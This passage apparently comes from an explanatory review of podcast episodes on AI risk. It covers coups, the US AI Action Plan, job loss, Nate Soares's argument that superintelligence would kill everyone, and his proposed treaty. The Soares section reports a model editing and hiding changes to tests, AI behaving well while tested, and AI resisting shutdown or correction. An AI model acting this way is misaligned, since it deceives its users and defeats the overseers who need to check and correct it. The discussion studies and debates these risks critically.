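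That would help with someone who drifts towards power, but it would do little to stop someone determined to take it. To stop a determined person, Davidson relies on AI systems that report suspicious activity and are harder to intimidate than human staff. But the same few people may decide how those systems behave, so the checks have to exist before the handover. Voters may not get a chance to intervene, because he expects the danger to appear and be settled within a single four-year term.

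### What the Action Plan contains

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes AI as a race that the United States must win. It recommends about 90 actions to federal agencies but isn't a law. The actions fall under three "pillars": faster innovation, more infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

The plan's section on the armed forces is the most relevant to Davidson. The White House wants the Department of Defense to "aggressively adopt" AI, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The department should list the tasks it most wants to automate and, after AI has done a task successfully, permanently switch that task to AI as soon as practicable. It should also arrange to have priority access to private computing power during a national emergency. Civilian agencies should give access to frontier language models to every employee whose work could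 benefit from them.

These measures encourage replacing people, though none of them puts robots under one person's command and many of the tasks are probably office work. The plan contains no rule about whom a military AI system should obey or when it should refuse. Davidson suggested on the podcast that AI companies could write safeguards against coups into their government contracts, though he also said that it isn't really legitimate for private companies to constrain a government. The limits would then have to come from Congress, the courts and the armed forces, and the plan doesn't call for them to set any.

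The procurement clause comes closer to such a limit. Under it, agencies should buy language models only from companies whose products are objective and "free from top-down ideological bias". Davidson also wants government AI to be nonpartisan, but the clause concerns what a system tells people rather than whom it serves, which is his concern. The executive branch also decides which models pass, so a president could favour models that suit him.

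On hidden loyalties, the White House acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produced a given output. It proposes a research programme, led by the military research agency DARPA, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on controlling AI systems. Davidson's second team would need these tools. But the plan mentions backdoors only in connection with foreign adversaries' AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, would evaluate American frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The government would also help companies guard against insider threats, but the aim is to protect their technology, and the insider in Davidson's scenario may be the head of the company.

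The plan's support for open models, which anyone can download and modify, would help keep one group from getting too far ahead. The plan also favours tighter export controls and lighter regulation, which might widen the American lead. Davidson supports both because he fears that AI companies will otherwise move to autocracies. He would presumably object more to the plan's treatment of state laws. Agencies are to consider limiting AI-related funding for states whose rules might make the money less effective, although the plan also promises not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. EPIC's *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the Senate had recently voted 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI regulation.

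According to AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan*, Trump signed three executive orders on the same day. One, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", turned the clause on ideological bias into instructions for federal buyers. Another sped up permits for data centres, and the third promoted exports of American AI.

In its March 2025 submission to the White House, FLI had asked for much more, including mandatory off-switches and a moratorium on systems that might escape human control. Even so, Michael Kleinman of FLI called parts of the plan a step in the right direction, according to Transformer's *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, and The Verge Today's *Trump ai action plan explainer* reports that the organisation was heartened to see the administration acknowledge serious risks.

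### Chace and Drago on work

The White House promises in the plan that AI will improve Americans' lives "by complementing their work—not replacing it". Sonderling (2025), the deputy secretary of labor, made the same case in *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America’s workforce* and predicted new high-paying jobs. But the plan also reflects some uncertainty, since it provides for retraining people who lose their jobs to AI and for a research hub to study AI's effects on employment. Two other guests on the podcast expected AI to replace people's work.

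Calum Chace, a writer on AI, compares workers with horses in the Future of Life Institute's *From Peak Horse to Peak Human*, released on 31 July. America had 22.5 million working horses in 1915, before engines replaced them, and has about 2 million horses today. Economists usually answer that automation creates wealth, which creates demand and new jobs. Chace accepts this, but says that machines will eventually do the new jobs too. He expects employment to hold up while people can still do something that machines can't, then to collapse quite suddenly. He proposes a "universal generous income", funded by taxing the owners of the machines, but admits that he doesn't know how to get there. There is a sensible reply to his argument, although Chace says he has never heard one. If machines remain scarce, it is most profitable to use them where their advantage is greatest and leave other work to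 people. That would preserve jobs, though wages might be too low to live on.

Luke Drago is more worried about people losing political power when nobody needs their work. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Confronting the Intelligence Curse*, a rebroadcast of his September interview, he starts from the "resource curse", in which governments that live on oil revenue have less reason to invest in their citizens. He argues that AI could have the same effect on every government and company, which he calls the "intelligence curse". Docker objected that societies look after pensioners who no longer work. Drago replied that pensioners spent decades working and bargaining for that protection. He says Norway escaped the resource curse because it had honest and capable institutions before it found oil. He cites Davidson's work on coups and expects mass unemployment to create the unrest in which one could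 succeed. His remedy is cheap, widely available AI, including open models made safe against tampering. He has a commercial interest in that future, because his company, Workshop Labs, is building private AI models for individual workers.

Drago expects companies to automate junior jobs first, then work upwards, which he calls "pyramid replacement". In the same interview he mentioned a new paper that found falling employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in certain fields, including software engineering, while in other fields AI was helping workers instead of replacing them. Docker asked whether interest rates or a weaker market could explain the drop. Drago said he had only skimmed the findings, but understood that the paper tried to isolate the effect of AI. He suggested checking whether the lost jobs are ones that AI can already do. Even if they are, a decline among the youngest workers in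 a few fields is far less than the sudden collapse Chace described.

### Federal policy since the plan

The administration has gone further against state AI laws than the plan did. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. On frontier AI, the administration moved somewhat closer to FLI's position. A June 2026 executive order set up an AI working group. FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre, called this "an important step in the right direction" in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), but added that voluntary frameworks were not enough.

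## Nate Soares on superintelligence, and If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Davidson worries about AI that obeys the wrong people, but Nate Soares thinks nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI obey anyone. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit more than 20 years old, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They mean the title literally. Soares told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that if anyone builds superintelligence, the most likely outcome is "literally everybody on the planet dying".

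Soares's Future of Life Institute interview lasts 100 minutes and closes with the case for an international ban. He explained the reasoning at length on other podcasts that autumn. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) was released in October, but Soares calls the book "forthcoming" in it, so he probably recorded it before the book came out.

### The argument in four steps

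1. Developers grow AI systems instead of crafting them. Engineers write the program that does the training, but nobody designs what comes out, so nobody chooses its goals precisely.
2. Training produces drives that differ from the ones the developers intended. The difference may hardly show while the system is weak.
3. Past some threshold of ability, a system with such drives could defeat the people who made it, and would have reasons to.
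4. The first failure at that level allows no second try.

The AI doesn't have to be conscious or hate anyone, because people would die as a side effect, as ants do when a builder puts up a skyscraper. Soares told Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, that runaway self-improvement is plausible but not central to his case. He doesn't offer a date. He suspects that today's language models will need another technical insight to reach superintelligence, while Yudkowsky gives them better odds of reaching it without one.

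### What training produces

If ordinary software malfunctions, a programmer can look for the faulty line of code. A language model consists of a vast set of numbers, which a training program adjusts slightly for each piece of data. Engineers understand this process but don't understand the model it produces. Soares's examples include ChatGPT's excessive flattery, which OpenAI tried to stop by adding an instruction, and the chatbot Grok, which called itself MechaHitler after Elon Musk tried to make it less "woke".

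OpenAI could also withdraw the flattering version and restore an earlier one, as it did in April 2025. But a developer can only do that while the model can't prevent it.

In *Nate Soares on Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, Rutt objected that the book exaggerates how opaque AI systems are. Researchers at Anthropic had found a pattern of activity inside Claude that corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, Claude kept mentioning the bridge. Soares replied that understanding had gone from "one out of a hundred to two out of a thousand". On those figures, researchers know twice as much, but the share of the system they understand has dropped from 1% to 0.2%. Soares made up the numbers to illustrate his point, and nobody has a good measure of either quantity. Rutt suggested that MIRI should say how much understanding would lower its concern, then moved on before Soares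 could answer.

The argument that training produces the wrong drives relies heavily on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection in effect trained humans to pass on their genes. When sugar and fat were scarce, a taste for them led people to eat well. Later the same taste led them to invent Oreos, and people who enjoyed sex invented birth control. Someone watching early humans would have seen them reproducing successfully, with the smarter ones having more children, but couldn't have told from this what humans would do once they had better technology.

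Greenberg asked why the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-5 shouldn't give people hope. Soares answered that two theories predict it equally well. Either the models have acquired the goals their developers want, or they have acquired odd drives that happen to produce the same behaviour in training. Good behaviour fits both theories, so he looks at the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated on programming tasks by editing the tests its code was supposed to pass. When a user complained, it would apologise, then edit the tests again and hide the change better. The hiding suggests that the model partly understood what the user wanted but did something else.

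He offers a similar explanation for why models invent legal cases. Developers first train a model to predict text, and a brief full of made-up citations looks more like a lawyer's work than "I don't know" does. A habit from that early training may be overpowering the later training to follow instructions. Soares calls this his most obvious guess.

If failures support the theory of odd drives, then a drop in failures must count against it, at least a little. Soares says that developers may simply be pushing the problem out of sight. That possibility makes a good record weak evidence against the theory, especially in situations the developers trained for, but good behavior in situations new to the models would still be some evidence against it.

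Evolution is also a poor model of AI training in one important respect. Natural selection can't look ahead, and it never tested what early humans would do with modern medicines, whereas AI developers can test a model in thousands of artificial situations, examine some of its workings and retrain it before release. Soares accepts this difference but doubts that retraining would help much, because he thinks drives that form early get tangled up with everything else, and another round of training gives you "a different set of weird drives". Human history is a single case of an optimisation process going off course, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

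Greenberg also asked whether an AI trained on human preferences would care at least partly about people. Soares compared this to how humans liked wolves enough to keep them, but bred them into dogs. An AI with some human-like concerns might likewise remake people to suit its other preferences. That would be horrible, but it isn't the same as everybody dying, so this argument supports a weaker claim than the book's title.

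### Why one failure might be enough

Soares expects an AI with strange goals to compete with people for resources, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and more computers. Greenberg pointed out that humans often decide they have enough. Soares replied that they usually stop one thing to do another, such as working less to see their families. Somebody could build a lazy AI, but companies wouldn't make money from it, and they already train chatbots out of refusing to work.

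An AI also can't achieve its goal if somebody switches it off or changes the goal. MIRI spent years looking for a simple mathematical model of an AI that would let people correct it, but each proposed solution had flaws. Soares takes this as a sign that the real problem is hard too. It is fair evidence that no easy solution exists, though a small group's failure doesn't prove that a larger effort would fail.

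The claim about a threshold comes from comparing humans with chimpanzees, whose brains are very similar to ours but who do no science at all. Nobody knows whether AI has a similar threshold, or where it would be. In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace raised the good objection that early humans had no cleverer species watching them, ready to shut them down. He compared an escaped AI to a criminal cartel, which governments have ways of fighting.

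Soares conceded that people might recover from some early AI escapes, but he thinks they couldn't after some later point, for instance once an AI can design its own biological material. He also doubts that anybody will be ready. Ten years ago, people assured MIRI that only trained gatekeepers would ever talk to a powerful AI and that nobody would connect one to the internet, but companies connected their models as soon as they could.

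Soares told Bateman that humanity could have figured out alignment if it had three retries. As an illustration, if each attempt independently had a 50% chance of working, four attempts would give a 94% chance of at least one success. Kokotajlo, by contrast, thinks alignment is solvable but expects companies to rush it.

The usual reply is that AI improves gradually, so each generation lets researchers test the methods they will use on the next. Soares agrees that they can learn a lot from weak systems. But a capable model may recognise a test and behave well until it no longer has to, and a method that works on a system that can't escape may fail on one that can. The earlier tests are informative if the first dangerous system is only slightly different from the last harmless one, but not if the gap is like that between chimpanzees and humans. Soares says the human transition didn't happen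 overnight, though, and people watching a slower change in AI would have some chance to notice it.

According to the Future of Life Institute show notes, Soares uses computer security to argue that alignment is "currently nearly impossible". Software that works for millions of ordinary users can still fail against a determined attacker, and a superintelligence that wanted to get around its restrictions would be a better attacker than any human. This is a persuasive argument that a hostile system would be hard to restrain, but a system with good goals would have no reason to look for a way around its restrictions. Soares doesn't want to restrain a hostile AI either. He told Bateman that the aim is to build one that is friendly to begin with. The security analogy therefore adds most to his case if the earlier claim about drives is true.

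### How certain the argument is

Soares thinks death is the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like current methods, though he says people often mishear him as warning of a tiny risk. His argument requires all four steps to hold. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be a 41% chance that all four were true.

The case for a ban doesn't depend on the higher figure, however. Bateman observed that many AI researchers accept the danger but reject the claim that they can't solve it. Soares replied that if a bridge had a 25% chance of collapsing, the city would close it. On The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025), he described a plane without landing gear whose crew are 80% sure they can build some during the flight. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, used similar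 language on the Dwarkesh Podcast, saying that developers will "make an alien mind with its own values and then gamble on that".

Greenberg passed on a listener's complaint that climate scientists produce data and models, whereas people who fear AI offer only theory. Soares answered that no meaningful statistics exist, and that a would-be dictator's good behavior while governing a village for a week is little evidence of what he will do with an army. He thinks the people building superintelligence should have to show that it is safe. This is a reasonable rule for a dangerous technology, but a lack of good tests should make us uncertain, so it can't also justify being nearly sure of disaster.

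David Dalrymple, known as davidad, has moved in the opposite direction. He directed a £59 million British research programme on AI with formal safety guarantees. His estimate of the chance of doom has fallen from 70% to 5%, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), in which he argued that global coordination on safe AI is no longer plausible. He focuses instead on whether aligned AI systems can recognise shared ideas of the good and defend them together. He cites as evidence what he sees as genuine wisdom in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Soares would presumably reply that a model with odd drives could sound just as wise.

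### What the ban would forbid

According to Wilbin, every major AI company plans to use AI to work out how to make powerful AI safe. Soares compares asking for the best available technical plan to asking an alchemist in the year 1100 for the best way to turn lead into gold, when everybody dies if the attempt fails. Physicists can now turn lead into gold with nuclear reactions, but the alchemist couldn't have. Soares also rejects a single careful project shared by all countries, because it too would get only one try.

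Soares told Rutt that AI companies are like five people roped together in fog near a cliff. Each step forward brings money and military power, but if one person falls, they all do, so a company that stops alone achieves little. Governments could stop them all, but he thinks most leaders still believe AI means chatbots.

He and Yudkowsky have published a draft treaty. As Soares described it to Rutt, an international body would monitor specialised AI chips and make sure nobody used them for new training runs above a certain size. Chips could contain hardware that stops them working unless they report in. Anyone could keep up to about eight Nvidia H100 chips, together worth over $100,000, in one place without monitoring. The treaty would also ban much of the research on making AI smarter than people, including work on efficient ways to train a model across scattered computers.

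Most people would notice little change under a freeze. Soares told Bateman that chatbots, self-driving cars and specialised medical AI could all continue, and that countries without them could catch up. Bateman worried that a freeze would leave the United States permanently ahead of everyone else. Soares suggested that the US could let other countries use its chips remotely for permitted work.

Monitoring is feasible for now because few factories can make the chips, and a large training run uses as much electricity as a small city. But a human runs on about 100 watts, so AI that uses far less power must be possible in principle. Rutt and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel once estimated that a different type of AI might reach human level on about a thousand ordinary processor cores. If that is even roughly right, counting chips won't be enough, and the treaty will depend on its ban on research.

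Rutt said that this sounded like tyranny, and in his notes on the episode he tentatively called the proposal a mistake. Soares compared it with the rules on enriching uranium, which hardly affect anybody who isn't enriching uranium. He also cited the physicist Leo Szilard, who persuaded colleagues to keep work on nuclear chain reactions from Hitler. The uranium comparison works better for data centres than for ideas, because inspectors can find a hall full of centrifuges more easily than an algorithm sent by email.

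If a country broke the treaty, Soares would start with diplomacy, then try sabotage such as Stuxnet, the computer virus that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, and use force only as a last resort. Bateman asked what would happen if the country had nuclear weapons. Soares said governments should make clear in advance that they fear superintelligence at least as much as nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors. Bateman pointed out that Stuxnet only delayed Iran, and that Israel and the United States later attacked it. The precedent isn't reassuring, since a superintelligence treaty would have to hold for much longer.

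Soares doesn't expect a ban to last forever. He would use the time to find ways of increasing human intelligence, in the hope that smarter people could solve alignment.

### Erkers on two other paths

Beatrice Erkers, who runs the Existential Hope programme at the Foresight Institute, discussed less drastic alternatives in the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025), released on 26 September. She and Linda Petrini had written two scenarios for the Foresight Institute. In one, developers build "tool AI", powerful systems that assist people but have little ability to act on their own. The other follows "d/acc", short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration, in which many groups develop technology independently and favour whatever makes society harder to damage, such as local power grids that keep running when the main one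 fails.

The episode covers the trade-off between safety and speed, and the scenarios include other drawbacks. Under d/acc, rich communities could afford several days of backup power while poor ones stayed vulnerable. Nearly every expert interviewed for the project preferred tool AI, at least for the near term, but a team member wrote in the launch discussion that they mostly saw it as an interim solution. Tool AI would leave open whether to build AGI later. It would also require companies not to sell more independent systems, and the scenarios don't remove the competition that Soares describes.

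Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* describes the two futures as starting points for criticism, not predictions. Anthony Aguirre and Emilia Javorsky of FLI were among the contributors. Aguirre returned to the subject in May 2026 in FLI's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)*, where he argued for legal liability, limits on access and international cooperation to keep AI tools under human control.

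### The book's reception and the ban since

The book reached the New York Times bestseller list within days. Bateman called it one of the most important books in years, but noted that its claim that nobody can currently solve alignment is a minority view. Rutt thought it would do good even if its argument was entirely wrong, because it made people take the risk seriously. Soares admitted to Bateman that governments had little interest in a ban, but said some members of Congress were worried in private and a few had begun to say so publicly.

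On 22 October 2025, FLI published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The statement is easier to sign than the treaty because it does not include chip limits, inspections or the use of force. In February 2026, the podcast released another episode on the idea, with Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI, who advocates a global ban on AI that can overpower people.

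Kokotajlo's team would slow AI down instead. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the US-China agreement in their plan would also spread power widely and stay reversible. Change would still be fast, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. Developers would keep making AI more capable and use the extra years to learn how to control it. The plan works only if what they learn from weaker systems still holds for stronger ones, an assumption Soares rejects.
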